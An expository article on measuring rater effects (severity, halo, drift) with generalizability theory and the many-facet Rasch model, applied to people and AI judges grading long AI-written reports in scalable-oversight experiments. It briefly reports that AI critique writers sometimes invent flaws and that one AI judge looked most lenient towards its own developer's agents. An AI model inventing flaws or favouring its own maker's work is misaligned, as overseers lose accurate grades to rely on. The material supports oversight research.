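# Educational measurement methods for rater effects in the grading of long AI-written work

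## Rater effects and where they enter an oversight experiment

Rater effects are systematic differences in grades that come from the grader rather than the work. Researchers in education and industrial psychology have studied them since the early twentieth century, mostly in school essays, professional examinations and employee appraisals. The same effects now occur when people or AI models grade long documents written by other AI models. Here, a judge is any person or AI model that assigns grades, which education researchers call a rater, and a report is the long AI-written document being graded.

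A 2026 case gives an idea of the size of rater effects. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers to fifteen recent scientific papers. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra audited all 135 resulting papers for research integrity. It checked, among other things, whether the reported numbers trace back to the agent's own result files and whether the description of the method matches the code. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-audited 30 of these papers with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions, rubric and scoring code. Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30, while Astra had passed 6. Yet both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's agents cleanest, Anthropic's next and the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) last.

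The two judges agreed on 22 papers and split on eight, seven of which passed only with Opus 5.5. Noise does not explain this one-sided disagreement, since each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of criteria when it graded the same paper again. Opus 5.5 failed only 5.4 percentage points fewer criteria per paper, but a paper must meet all of its roughly eighteen criteria to pass the audit, so slight leniency on each makes a paper much more likely to pass.

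The two judges agreed on which group of agents wrote the cleaner papers, at least on these 30, but one judge's count of trustworthy papers was double the other's. The data cannot show which judge is closer to the truth, because no human expert reviewed the disagreements. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the gap may not be due to the models alone. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, which looks suspicious, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

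### Severity, central tendency, halo and drift

Severity is a judge's tendency to grade lower than others whatever the quality of the work, and leniency is the opposite. *Taming Scylla* (2026), a study of coding agents, had three Claude models judge the same work in seven test conditions. Opus never gave the top grade, and its scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.96, while Haiku gave perfect scores in five of the seven conditions. Seven runs are very few, but the pattern looks like a difference in severity. *Taming Scylla* averages the three judges' scores to capture the true quality, which is hard to reconcile with its remark that the perfect scores were mistaken. Averaging a lenient and a severe judge gives a score between theirs, which need not be the true quality. In examinations with a pass mark, severity can determine who passes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles,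 2026) cites a study of the British MRCP clinical examinations for physicians in which the examiner's strictness alone reversed about one result in twenty-five.

A judge with central tendency overuses the middle of the scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gives the example of a judge who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Reports of quite different quality then get similar grades. Grades can instead bunch at one end of the scale. The paper reanalyzes the grades that 15 trained people gave to news summaries, and most of them gave few low grades and many 7s, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. They may have been unable to tell good summaries from very good ones, or the summaries may have been accurate and coherent, in which case the high grades are not an error.

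Halo is agreement between one judge's grades on different criteria, the separately graded dimensions of a rubric, beyond what the work itself explains. A judge who grades a report's statistics highly because they enjoy its fluent prose shows halo. Grades without halo should still agree to some extent, because an agent that is careful with its statistics is probably careful with its argument too.

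Drift is a change in a judge's severity or use of the scale over time, or between versions of a model. The writing teacher Peter Elbow noticed that he got better at finding mistakes each year while each new class was as unskilled as the last, so he found more mistakes per page and could easily have believed that students were getting worse. An AI judge can drift suddenly when its prompts are revised. Challen and Zilles built an AI examiner that questions students in a typed conversation, and they tested it on simulated students with a fixed level of knowledge about an invented topic. After a mid-semester revision of the prompts, the weaker simulated students received the wrong grades. The revision covered both the model that asks the questions and the model that grades, so the questions may have changed too. These regression tests caught the error before it affected any real students.

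### From school marks to the 1980 review

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two high-school English papers to 200 teachers and analysed 142 sets of marks. Marks for a single paper differed by as much as 35 or 40 points on a 100-point scale, and 22 teachers failed a paper that the student's own teacher had passed. Some schools passed students at 70 and others at 75, but that made little difference to the median mark (recounted in Brimi, 2011, *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*).

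Starch and Elliott expected teachers to agree more closely when marking mathematics, but the teachers agreed less. According to *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005), Starch and Elliott suspected that some teachers marked down a script for its poor appearance while others ignored this. Teachers disagreed even more on a history examination. In 1913, Starch and Elliott concluded that the variability was "a function of the examiner and of the method of examination", whatever the subject.

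Differences in severity surely explain some of this, but not all of it. In its summary of the studies, *What We Know About Grading* reports that the 1912 teachers also disagreed about which of the two English papers was better. A strict teacher gives both papers lower marks but ranks them in the same order, much as the two AI judges ranked the three groups in the same order. Teachers who reverse the order are seeing different things in the papers or valuing them differently, and adjusting for strictness will not reconcile their rankings.

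Brimi repeated the exercise a century later with teachers from one American school district, all trained in the same scheme for assessing writing. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave the same student essay marks from 50 to 96. The essay argued that abortion should be illegal, and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views may have widened the range. Because the teachers graded only one essay, the study also cannot distinguish a teacher who is strict in general from one who disliked this essay.

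Halo has a separate origin, in the rating of people. In 1915, Thorndike noticed that ratings of employees at two large corporations were suspiciously similar across traits as different as intelligence, industry and technical skill. He found the same in army officers' ratings by their superiors, and described a constant error of "suffusing ratings of special features with a halo" (Thorndike, 1920). Some of his figures appear in the book *Procedures in employment psychology*. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique. The correlation with physique suggests halo most clearly, because few people would expect it to be so strongly linked to intelligence, whereas leadership and intelligence may well go together in fact.

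By 1922 the psychologist Forrest Kingsbury had listed halo, high and low raters, and a fear of making distinctions, which is close to the modern set of rater effects. Decades later, researchers still measured these effects in different ways. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles published from 1975 to 1977 in three journals of applied and organizational psychology. They found four ways of computing halo, three of computing severity, and four of computing central tendency or the related restriction of range, so two studies that both reported on "halo" could have measured different things.

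Saal and colleagues' criticism of the most popular severity index still applies. The index compares a judge's average grade with the midpoint of the scale and counts anything above the midpoint as leniency. This assumes that the average person under review is mediocre, which employers try to prevent by selecting and training staff. The same problem arises with AI-written reports, because a judge who gives mostly high grades to a strong model may be right. Other definitions in the review compare the judge with the ratee's true level of performance, which the review notes psychologists can never observe. The remaining option is to compare judges who grade the same work, as the field's two main tools do. Generalizability theory estimates variance components, which are the shares of the spread in grades due to judges, to the work and to their combinations. The many-facet Rasch model places the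 severity of judges and the quality of the work on one scale.

### What an oversight experiment measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at a task. It is hard to study directly, because if nobody can check the task, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes a way around this, based on AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's idea of sandwiching. The experimenter picks tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI models fail. Non-specialists then attempt the tasks with AI assistance, and the experimenter uses the specialists' answers to judge how well they did. The non-specialists stand in for future supervisors working on tasks beyond any human's expertise.

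An overseer is a judge whose grading ability the experiment tests. A reference grader is a judge, usually an expert, whose grades serve as the standard for scoring the overseers. The protocol is the procedure an overseer follows, such as grading alone, grading after watching two AI models debate, or grading with a critique written by an AI model. The experiment is normally run to compare protocols. Critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cautions that the models writing them sometimes invent problems.

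Early experiments used questions with fixed answers. Anthropic's participants worked on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and on a time-limited version of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on long passages. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or participants working unaided. Each answer on these tests is right or wrong and the score is a count of correct answers, so the overseer's severity hardly affects it.

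Later work has moved towards longer and more open material. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), two groups judged long-form answers from GPT-4 and could check the claims online, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to research them. The grading scale matters more as the material becomes longer and more open. Suppose an overseer gives a report 2 out of 4 and the expert's reference grade is 3. The overseer may have missed the report's merits or found a flaw that the expert overlooked. Or the overseer may understand the report exactly as the expert does, and rank a hundred reports in the same order, but set a slightly higher bar for a 3. A measure based only on matching grades counts all three as the same error.

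### The same effect in two roles

Whether severity is a nuisance depends on whose it is. A reference grader's severity is error, and the experimenter should remove it. *Into the Unknown* shows how it gets in. To check the AI judge, the experimenters sent the author of each original paper three AI-written follow-ups, one from each of three agents, in random order and without names. Among other things, the author said whether each came anywhere near the original's standard. An exacting author lowers the verdicts on all three, and from outside this looks the same as three weak papers. Comparisons between the agents escape the problem, because every author saw one paper from each. Comparisons between topics do not. (Removing severity does not make experts agree, of course: in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts comparing pairs of AI-written research reports sided with one another only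 58% of the time.)

An overseer's severity may be part of the result. If overseers will decide which AI-written reports an organization acts on, an overseer who passes twice as many as another provides a different safeguard, and adjusting for that difference removes information the organization needs. If the grades serve only to rank reports, and one overseer grades them all, constant severity doesn't affect the ranking.

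Protocols can also change how people use a scale. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a machine-learning paper on the basis of one AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original conference reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence, since it compares two separate groups of four people on one paper. But if a shared critique does bring overseers' ratings closer together, that is an effect of the protocol, and it could be mistaken for improved reliability when the overseers agree only because they read the same complaints.

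### An invented experiment

The following experiment is invented to show how each method works on the same material. An AI agent has written 60 reports. Six judges, A to F, grade them on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 4 (sound throughout). The judges are overseers, capable generalists who lack expert knowledge of the topics, and experts supply the reference grades. Under one protocol, the judge sees only the report. Under the other, the judge also sees an AI model's critique, which lists suspected flaws, some of which are real. The experimenter wants to know whether the critique improves grading.

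With only six judges, one unusual judge supplies a sixth of the data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that testing companies employ very large pools of trained, long-serving raters, so a few unusual ones do limited damage, whereas AI evaluation often relies on smaller and less well-trained groups.

Suppose the average grade is lower with the critique than without it. The critique may have shown the judges real flaws, lowering grades for the flawed reports but not for the sound ones. It may have made the judges harsher on all the reports. Or it may have had no effect, and the harsher judges did more of their grading with the critique. Correcting for each judge's overall severity would remove the difference caused by this uneven assignment. Correcting for each judge's severity separately with and without the critique would also remove any general harshness the critique caused, and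 the experimenter might then wrongly report that the critique had no side effects.

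## How much of a grade is due to the judge: generalizability theory

Suppose all six judges in the invented experiment grade all 60 reports without seeing the critique. Some of the variation in their 360 grades comes from the reports, some from the judges' severity, and some from judges disagreeing about particular reports. Generalizability theory, or G theory, is a method for measuring how much variation comes from each source and predicting how reliable the grades would be with more or fewer judges.

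The psychologist Lee Cronbach developed generalizability theory (G theory) with Goldine Gleser and Nageswari Rajaratnam. According to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, they had largely finished the basic theory in technical reports of 1960 and 1961, which they revised into three journal articles. The first article came out in 1963 and a book followed in 1972. The earlier approach, now called classical test theory, treats a score as a true score plus one error term, and combines the effects of a strict judge, an unlucky topic and a tired afternoon in that one term. G theory separates these sources of error. The fifth edition of the field's handbook, *Educational Measurement* (2026), presents G theory as one of three main frameworks for reliability, alongside classical test theory and item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model.

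### Splitting a grade into parts

When every judge grades every report once, each grade is a sum of four parts:

grade = overall average + report effect + judge effect + remainder

The report effect is the difference between a report's average grade, over all the judges the experimenter would accept, and the overall average. The judge effect is the judge's leniency or severity. The remainder is the part of a grade that these two effects don't explain, such as when judge C gives report 12 a higher grade than C's leniency and the report's quality would predict. It combines C's stable opinion of report 12 with one-time errors, such as misreading a table. To separate them, C would have to grade report 12 again without remembering the first grade, which is easy for an AI model but hard for a person who spent two hours on the report.

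The parts are uncorrelated by definition, so their variances add up:

σ²(grade) = σ²(report) + σ²(judge) + σ²(judge × report, with residual)

Each term on the right is a variance component. In the invented experiment, the components are 0.32 for reports, 0.08 for judges and 0.24 for the judge-by-report term, for a total of 0.64. Half of the variance therefore comes from the reports, an eighth from the judges' severity, and three eighths from their disagreements about particular reports. Correcting every judge's severity perfectly would still leave most of the error.

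A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components. With complete data, it does so by subtraction. The 0.24 is the variance left in the individual grades after removing each report's average and each judge's average. The 60 report averages have a variance of 0.36, but part of that is chance, because the disagreements of six judges do not cancel completely. That part is 0.24 divided by 6, or 0.04, which leaves 0.32 for differences between reports. The six judge averages have a variance of 0.084, of which 0.24 divided by 60, or 0.004, is leftover disagreement and 0.08 is differences in severity.

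### Projecting other designs

The experimenter can now predict how well a different number of judges would do, which is the purpose of a decision study, or D study. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives the rule for an average over several judges: divide every component that involves judges by the number of judges. There are two kinds of error to compute, where n is the number of judges per report:

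relative error variance = σ²(judge × report) / n

absolute error variance = σ²(judge) / n + σ²(judge × report) / n

Each has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(report) / [σ²(report) + relative error variance]

dependability coefficient = σ²(report) / [σ²(report) + absolute error variance]

The generalizability coefficient applies when the grades are used only to compare reports and the same judges graded all of them, because a judge's constant severity then shifts every report's grade equally. The dependability coefficient applies when a grade has to meet a fixed standard, for example if an organization acts on every report that averages 3 or more. It also applies when different judges grade different reports, even if the experimenter only wants a ranking, because differences in severity can then change the ranking.

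| Judges per report | Generalizability (relative) | Dependability (absolute) | Absolute standard error, in grade points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.23 |

Researchers often treat a coefficient of 0.80 as good enough, though this is only a convention. The standard error, the square root of the absolute error variance, may be more useful. With one judge, it is more than half a grade on a scale of only four grades.

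A generalizability analysis depends on which judges the experimenter would accept. In Brennan's example, one investigator accepts college instructors with a PhD in English, while a colleague might want high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the two investigators will get different variance components, and neither one's results apply to the other's judges.

The D study also assumes that additional judges resemble the ones already in the data. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) reports a study in which two trained human raters and seven AI models scored 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. With two raters and two essays of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the AI models. On the email-writing tasks, a panel of one human and two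 AI models was less reliable than one human and one AI model, because two thirds of the larger panel's weight went to the AI models, which were noisier. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between human and AI reliability is weak evidence about current models.

### Measuring overseers and protocols instead of reports

School examinations are nearly always used to measure students. An oversight experiment may instead measure the overseers or the protocols, and then a variance component that would count as error in an examination can become the quantity of interest.

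To measure how the six overseers differ in severity, the experimenter treats the judge component of 0.08 as the signal and the judge-by-report term, divided by the number of reports, as the error. With all 60 reports the coefficient is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.24/60), or 0.95. With ten reports that every overseer grades, it is 0.77. If each overseer grades ten different reports, the differences between the reports also count as error, and the coefficient falls to 0.59. Grades that are barely adequate for judging reports can therefore be excellent for comparing the overseers' severity.

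To measure a judge's skill rather than severity, the experimenter can replace each grade with its distance from the reference grade and split up the variance of those distances. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, do something close to this with 16 AI models that rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. For each rating, they took the squared gap between the model's score and a measure of how much the teacher's students learned, then divided the variation in these gaps among transcripts, rating tasks, models and prompts. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. If those models were the overseers in an experiment, most of the variation in their errors would not help distinguish good overseers from bad ones.

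When the experiment compares protocols, both judges and reports are sources of error. The awkward term is the protocol-by-judge component, the extent to which the critique helps some overseers more than others. Say that the experimenter scores accuracy as the distance from the reference grade, and that this component is 0.02. With six overseers and an unlimited supply of reports, the difference between the two protocols still has a standard error of √(2 × 0.02 / 6), about 0.08 of a grade. A 95% interval with so few overseers is about 0.21 either way. (A reliability coefficient would not help here, since with two protocols the "variance between protocols" rests on a single difference.)

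### The single-judge ceiling

The same thing happens in benchmarks where one AI judge grades many systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a single-author preprint, takes the AI system as the thing to measure and writes the relative error variance as

σ²(system × item)/I + σ²(system × judge)/J + σ²(system × item × judge)/(I × J) + σ²(repeat)/(I × J × R)

where I is the number of test items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge grades the same answer. Now set J to 1 and let I grow without limit. Every term with I underneath shrinks to nothing, and only σ²(system × judge) remains. The generalizability coefficient therefore cannot rise above

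σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

however many items the benchmark contains. If a judge has a taste for the way one system writes, the taste affects every item, and a thousand more items only measure it more precisely. As Anand acknowledges, the algebra is a standard piece of G theory. The preprint's contribution is to measure how high the ceiling is.

Anand collected about 350,000 judgments on 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine AI judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely. Three of the judges were probes: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider. Anand treats the other six as the panel someone would assemble today.

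| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80, nine-judge panel | Judges needed for 0.80, six-judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The judge counts assume 30 items and three repeats. The nine-judge figures look alarming and the six-judge figures mostly do not, even though both use the same items, rubric and scores from those six judges. A reliability figure for an AI judge therefore means little unless the experimenter says which other judges count as acceptable. The intervals are also wide. For MT-Bench with the six current judges, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether one judge could reach 0.80.

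The grading procedure had as much influence as the panel. When the judges graded MT-Bench answers with the benchmark's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers instead of Anand's generic rubric, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. An experimenter who can hire only three overseers might do better to improve the rubric than to look for a fourth.

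Comparing answers in pairs raised the ceiling to 0.986, which nearly removed it. Four judges saw each system's answer next to an answer from a fixed baseline model and said which was better, twice in each order. This result rests on only 11 systems, some of them old and easy to tell apart, but the ceiling was still above 0.95 without the 2023 models. However, pairwise judging brought a position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Showing every pair in both orders balances the bias. That is easy with an AI judge, but a person can hardly read the same two long reports a second time as if they were new, so an experiment with human overseers would have to vary the order between overseers.

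A preference for one report over another also doesn't show whether either is good. Pairwise judging suits experiments that compare agents or reports, but it can't replace grades when an overseer must decide which reports an organization may rely on.

The ceiling also applies to human judges. Anand reanalyzed an older dataset in which experts and crowd workers had rated news summaries from 16 systems. The system-by-judge component was 0.34 times the system component for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers, which puts their single-judge ceilings at about 0.75 and 0.60. For AI judges the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.13. Anand warns that this analysis covers one dimension of one dated task and probably makes the AI judges look better than they are.

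### Asking the same judge again

One inexpensive response to noisy AI grades is to call the judge several times and average the results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), also a single-author preprint, is the largest test of this on essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data, but kept the record in the author's own files, so no one else can confirm the timing.

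The study covers 977 Portuguese student essays, written as practice for the Brazilian national examination ENEM, and 1,400 English student essays. Twelve AI judges from four providers scored them three times each at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is). One judge became unavailable before the English essays were scored. Every judge scored every Portuguese essay, and the variance in those essays' total scores, which run from 0 to 1000, breaks down as follows.

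| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay (within a topic) | 56.7% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% |
| Repeat by the same judge | 7.8% |
| Topic | 3.5% |
| Judge by topic | 1.0% |

Repeated calls to the same judge average out only the 7.8% share. The judge component is large because the most lenient and the most severe judge differed by 219 points on average. On these figures, one call to one judge has a dependability of about 0.59 for essays on the same topic. Unlimited calls to that judge would raise it to 0.64, while one call to each of three judges would raise it to 0.81. Sunkavalli sampled the essays to cover the whole range of human scores and took them from only eight topics, so the shares would differ on another collection.

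The same data give a much higher dependability if the only question is whether a judge would reproduce its own score, because the repeat component is then the only error. By that standard, nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of at least 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. One judge gave identical scores every time at temperature zero. But a judge that scores every essay 150 points too low will do so on every call, so averaging ten calls does not remove the error. Four sets of essays had two trained human raters, and the best AI judge came closer to the human scores than the second human rater did on only one of them.

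Anand reached the same conclusion by comparing ways to divide a fixed number of calls. For every total the preprint examined, the smallest error came from calling each judge once per item and using the remaining calls for more items and more judges. Stored answers can also make judges look more consistent than they are. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated calls returned a stored copy of the earlier answer, so the judges seemed to have no random error.

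Even when a panel's judges differ, its grades converge on the panel's average opinion, which may be wrong. On the news summaries, Anand increased the number of judges from one to nine and the number of items from 10 to 50, and the generalizability coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959. The correlation between the resulting ranking of systems and the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving well before the numbers of judges and items reached their maximum.

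### Topics

In a comparison of how well AI agents write reports, the reports are only a sample of what each agent can do, and much of the result depends on which topics the experimenter picked. Educational researchers found the same problem in tests where students carry out a task instead of ticking answers. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analyzed five datasets, three from schools and two from the US Navy and Marine Corps. In one school task, students used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six sealed boxes. In another, they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry surroundings.

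Early evaluators of such tests worried about inconsistent raters, but previous studies, including some by the same researchers, had found little cause for concern. In these datasets too, trained raters scored consistently, but students who did well on one task often did not do well on the next. The researchers concluded that measuring a student reliably takes many tasks. The finding about tasks probably carries over to long AI-written reports, but the finding about raters may not, since it is easier to agree on whether a student identified the contents of a box than on whether a literature review is sound.

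Brennan's module uses an invented writing test to show what this means for a budget. The variance components are 0.25 for students, 0.15 for the student-by-topic interaction, 0.04 for the student-by-rater interaction, and 0.12 for the three-way interaction with residual error. With a budget of six grades per student, the generalizability coefficient is 0.59 if six raters grade one essay and 0.75 if one rater grades six essays on different topics.

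Experimenters usually measure agreement by having two judges grade the same reports and reporting the correlation, which doesn't account for the choice of task. In the study by Song and colleagues, this figure was 0.75 for human raters on story-writing tasks and 0.85 on emails. The coefficients fell to 0.57 and 0.54 once the calculation also allowed for the fact that another task might have ranked the students differently.

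Cronbach and three colleagues objected in 1997 that the 1993 result might have another explanation. Students usually do each task once, so when a student does badly on the sow bugs, the data can't show whether the student is bad at that kind of task or had a bad day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up to the 1993 paper by the same researchers, summarizes the objection. With AI agents, the experimenter can easily test which explanation is right by having each agent write two or three reports on the same topic in separate runs. If these reports differ in quality as much as reports on different topics do, the agent is erratic, and adding topics will help no more than adding runs.

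Overseers also grade some topics better than others. An overseer who grades economics reports well may grade virology reports badly. An overseer's accuracy on five topics is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy in general, even if they graded many reports on each.

### When all the reports are about equally good

A reliability coefficient compares the differences between reports with the error, so it falls when the reports become more alike, even if the judges grade as well as before. Suppose that a better AI agent replaces the one in the invented experiment and the report component falls from 0.32 to 0.08. The judges' components stay the same, and so does the standard error in grade points for a given number of judges. But with one judge, the generalizability coefficient falls from 0.57 to 0.25. With three judges it falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and it takes twelve judges to get back to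 0.80.

This matters for AI-written work because the interesting comparisons are usually between strong systems. When Anand kept only ten frontier models, the share of variance due to the systems fell to 2.8% on MT-Bench and to 1.9% on the items selected to distinguish between systems. The share was higher on Arena-Hard, at 15.7%. A single judge would put two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

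Judges may also be less reliable on work of middling quality. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four physics instructors and GPT-4o grade 20 handwritten exam answers. The instructors and the model agreed less on middling answers, where a student had part of the reasoning right, than on the strongest and weakest ones. Twenty answers are very few, but the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a narrow range of quality can both reduce the signal and increase the error.

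Tang and colleagues chose answers that ranged from high to low performance, as Sunkavalli did with the essays. That is a sensible way to study judges, but it raises the coefficient. Similarly, overseers will appear highly reliable in an experiment that mixes a few obviously broken reports with sound ones. The coefficient will not hold in practice if most of the reports they see are fairly good and have flaws that are hard to spot.

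### Few reports, and hours for each grade

The variance components are estimates, and they may be poor ones in an oversight experiment. In the invented experiment, the severity component of 0.08 comes from the averages of only six judges. If judges' severities follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.50. At the top of that interval, the dependability of one judge would be 0.30 instead of 0.50. Adding reports hardly narrows the interval, because its width depends mainly on the number of judges.

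Having few reports makes the estimate of the report variance component similarly imprecise. With 60 reports, the three-judge generalizability coefficient of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.86, if the error is taken as known. With eight reports, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.95, so the procedure could be useless or excellent. Even with 42 systems, Anand found that the interval for the system variance was wider than the estimate, while the smallest detectable difference between two systems was accurate to about 7%. The smallest detectable difference does not depend on how much the systems vary overall, so a small study can report it, or the standard error, with more confidence than a coefficient.

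Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the six judges happen to have almost identical averages, subtracting the leftover disagreement gives a negative estimate of the variance in severity. Song and colleagues used the common remedy of replacing negative estimates with zero, but a zero doesn't mean the judges are equally strict.

Grading time keeps the numbers small. If reading and grading a long report takes two hours, the complete set of 360 grades takes 720 hours, not counting any grading with the critique. Most studies will therefore have missing grades, with each report going to only two or three of the judges. Chiu's (1999) dissertation on this situation, *Scoring Performance Assessments Based on Judgements*, warns that variance components can be unstable and potentially invalid when the analysis uses only a limited part of the data, and that missing grades are common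 in real testing programs.

A pilot study can show where to spend grading time. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), another single-author preprint, tried this on a safety benchmark in which three AI judges decided whether 141 responses from AI systems were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average, and disagreements between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. The D study projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while 120 times the cost would cut it by only a further 5%. In another of Messing's applications, a small pilot led to the same design advice as a run eight times larger.

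Those were calls to AI models, though, and making eight times as many is affordable. With human overseers, the pilot may use up much of the budget. It is probably still worth having two or three overseers grade the same dozen reports first, because a component as large as Messing's 43.8% would show up even in a sample that small, and it is better to find it before 700 hours of grading than after.

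G theory estimates how much judges differ in severity but, as *Rasch-based Generalizability Theory* points out, it does not adjust anyone's score for having had a lenient or a strict judge. A report graded by the two strictest of the six judges keeps its low average, and the variance component of 0.08 does not help whoever has to decide about that report.

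## How strict each judge is: the many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates how strict each judge is and adjusts the grades to compensate, so a report graded by two strict judges has its grade raised by roughly the amount their strictness lowered it. It extends a model for ordinary tests that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In Rasch's model, the chance that someone answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. In the late 1980s John Michael Linacre, at the University of Chicago, added other factors, called facets, mainly the severity of judges. Most later work cites his 1989 book *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*.

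### The equation

The model compares neighbouring grades. For a given report, criterion and judge,

ln [P(grade k) / P(grade k − 1)] = report quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity − threshold k

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge gives grade k instead of k − 1, measured in logits. At 0 logits the two grades are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of the higher grade by about 2.7. A criterion is difficult if good grades on it are rare regardless of the report, as they might be for originality. The threshold for grade k is the quality at which a report is equally likely to get k or k − 1 from a judge of severity 0 on a criterion of difficulty 0. In the simplest version all judges share thresholds, and a common variant gives each judge their own.

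If a report has quality 1, a criterion has difficulty 0, and the thresholds for grades 2, 3 and 4 are −2, 0 and 2, then for a judge of severity 0 the log-odds are 3 for a 2 rather than a 1, 1 for a 3 rather than a 2, and −1 for a 4 rather than a 3. For a judge of severity 1, each of these is lower by 1. The probabilities of the four grades add up to 1, so the log-odds determine them.

| Grade | Judge of severity 0 | Judge of severity 1 |
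|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 44% |
| 3 | 57% | 44% |
| 4 | 21% | 6% |
| Average grade | 2.98 | 2.50 |

The stricter judge gives this report about half a grade less. For a report of quality 3, the difference would be only 0.31 of a grade (3.40 instead of 3.71), because the scale stops at 4 and both judges' grades bunch up below it. The same difference in severity, measured in logits, therefore changes the grade by different amounts for different reports, so adding half a grade to everything the strict judge graded would not correct for it.

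### Estimating severity and adjusting the grades

In a real study, nobody knows the qualities or the severities, so a program starts with a guess for each and calculates the total expected for each judge, report and criterion. If judge C's actual total is lower than expected, the program raises C's severity. If report 12's total is higher than expected, it raises the report's quality. It repeats this until the expected totals match the actual ones. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) point out that the totals contain all the information needed for the estimates. Two reports with the same judges, criteria and total get the same quality estimate, however the grades were distributed.

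The probabilities depend only on differences between the numbers, so adding 1 to every report's quality and every judge's severity leaves them unchanged. The program therefore has to fix a zero point, usually by setting the judges' average severity to 0. The judges' sets of reports must also overlap enough to link all the judges, directly or through other judges.

The adjusted grade, often called the fair grade, is the average grade a report would get from a judge of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. Suppose report 12 averages 2.50 from judges of severity 1, and report 40 averages 2.98 from judges of severity −1. Report 12 has a quality of 1 and an adjusted grade of 2.98, while report 40 has a quality of 0 and an adjusted grade of 2.50, so report 12 ranks higher after the adjustment.

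Linacre and colleagues found a similar case in a certification examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue samples for the microscope. Fifteen judges graded 287 candidates on 15 items, with three judges per candidate. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but their estimated abilities were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits, because the first had severe judges and the second had lenient ones. With a pass mark of 30, the first would have failed and the second passed. Most candidates' rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between raw scores and adjusted measures, so the adjustment mainly matters to the few who get unusually severe or lenient judges.

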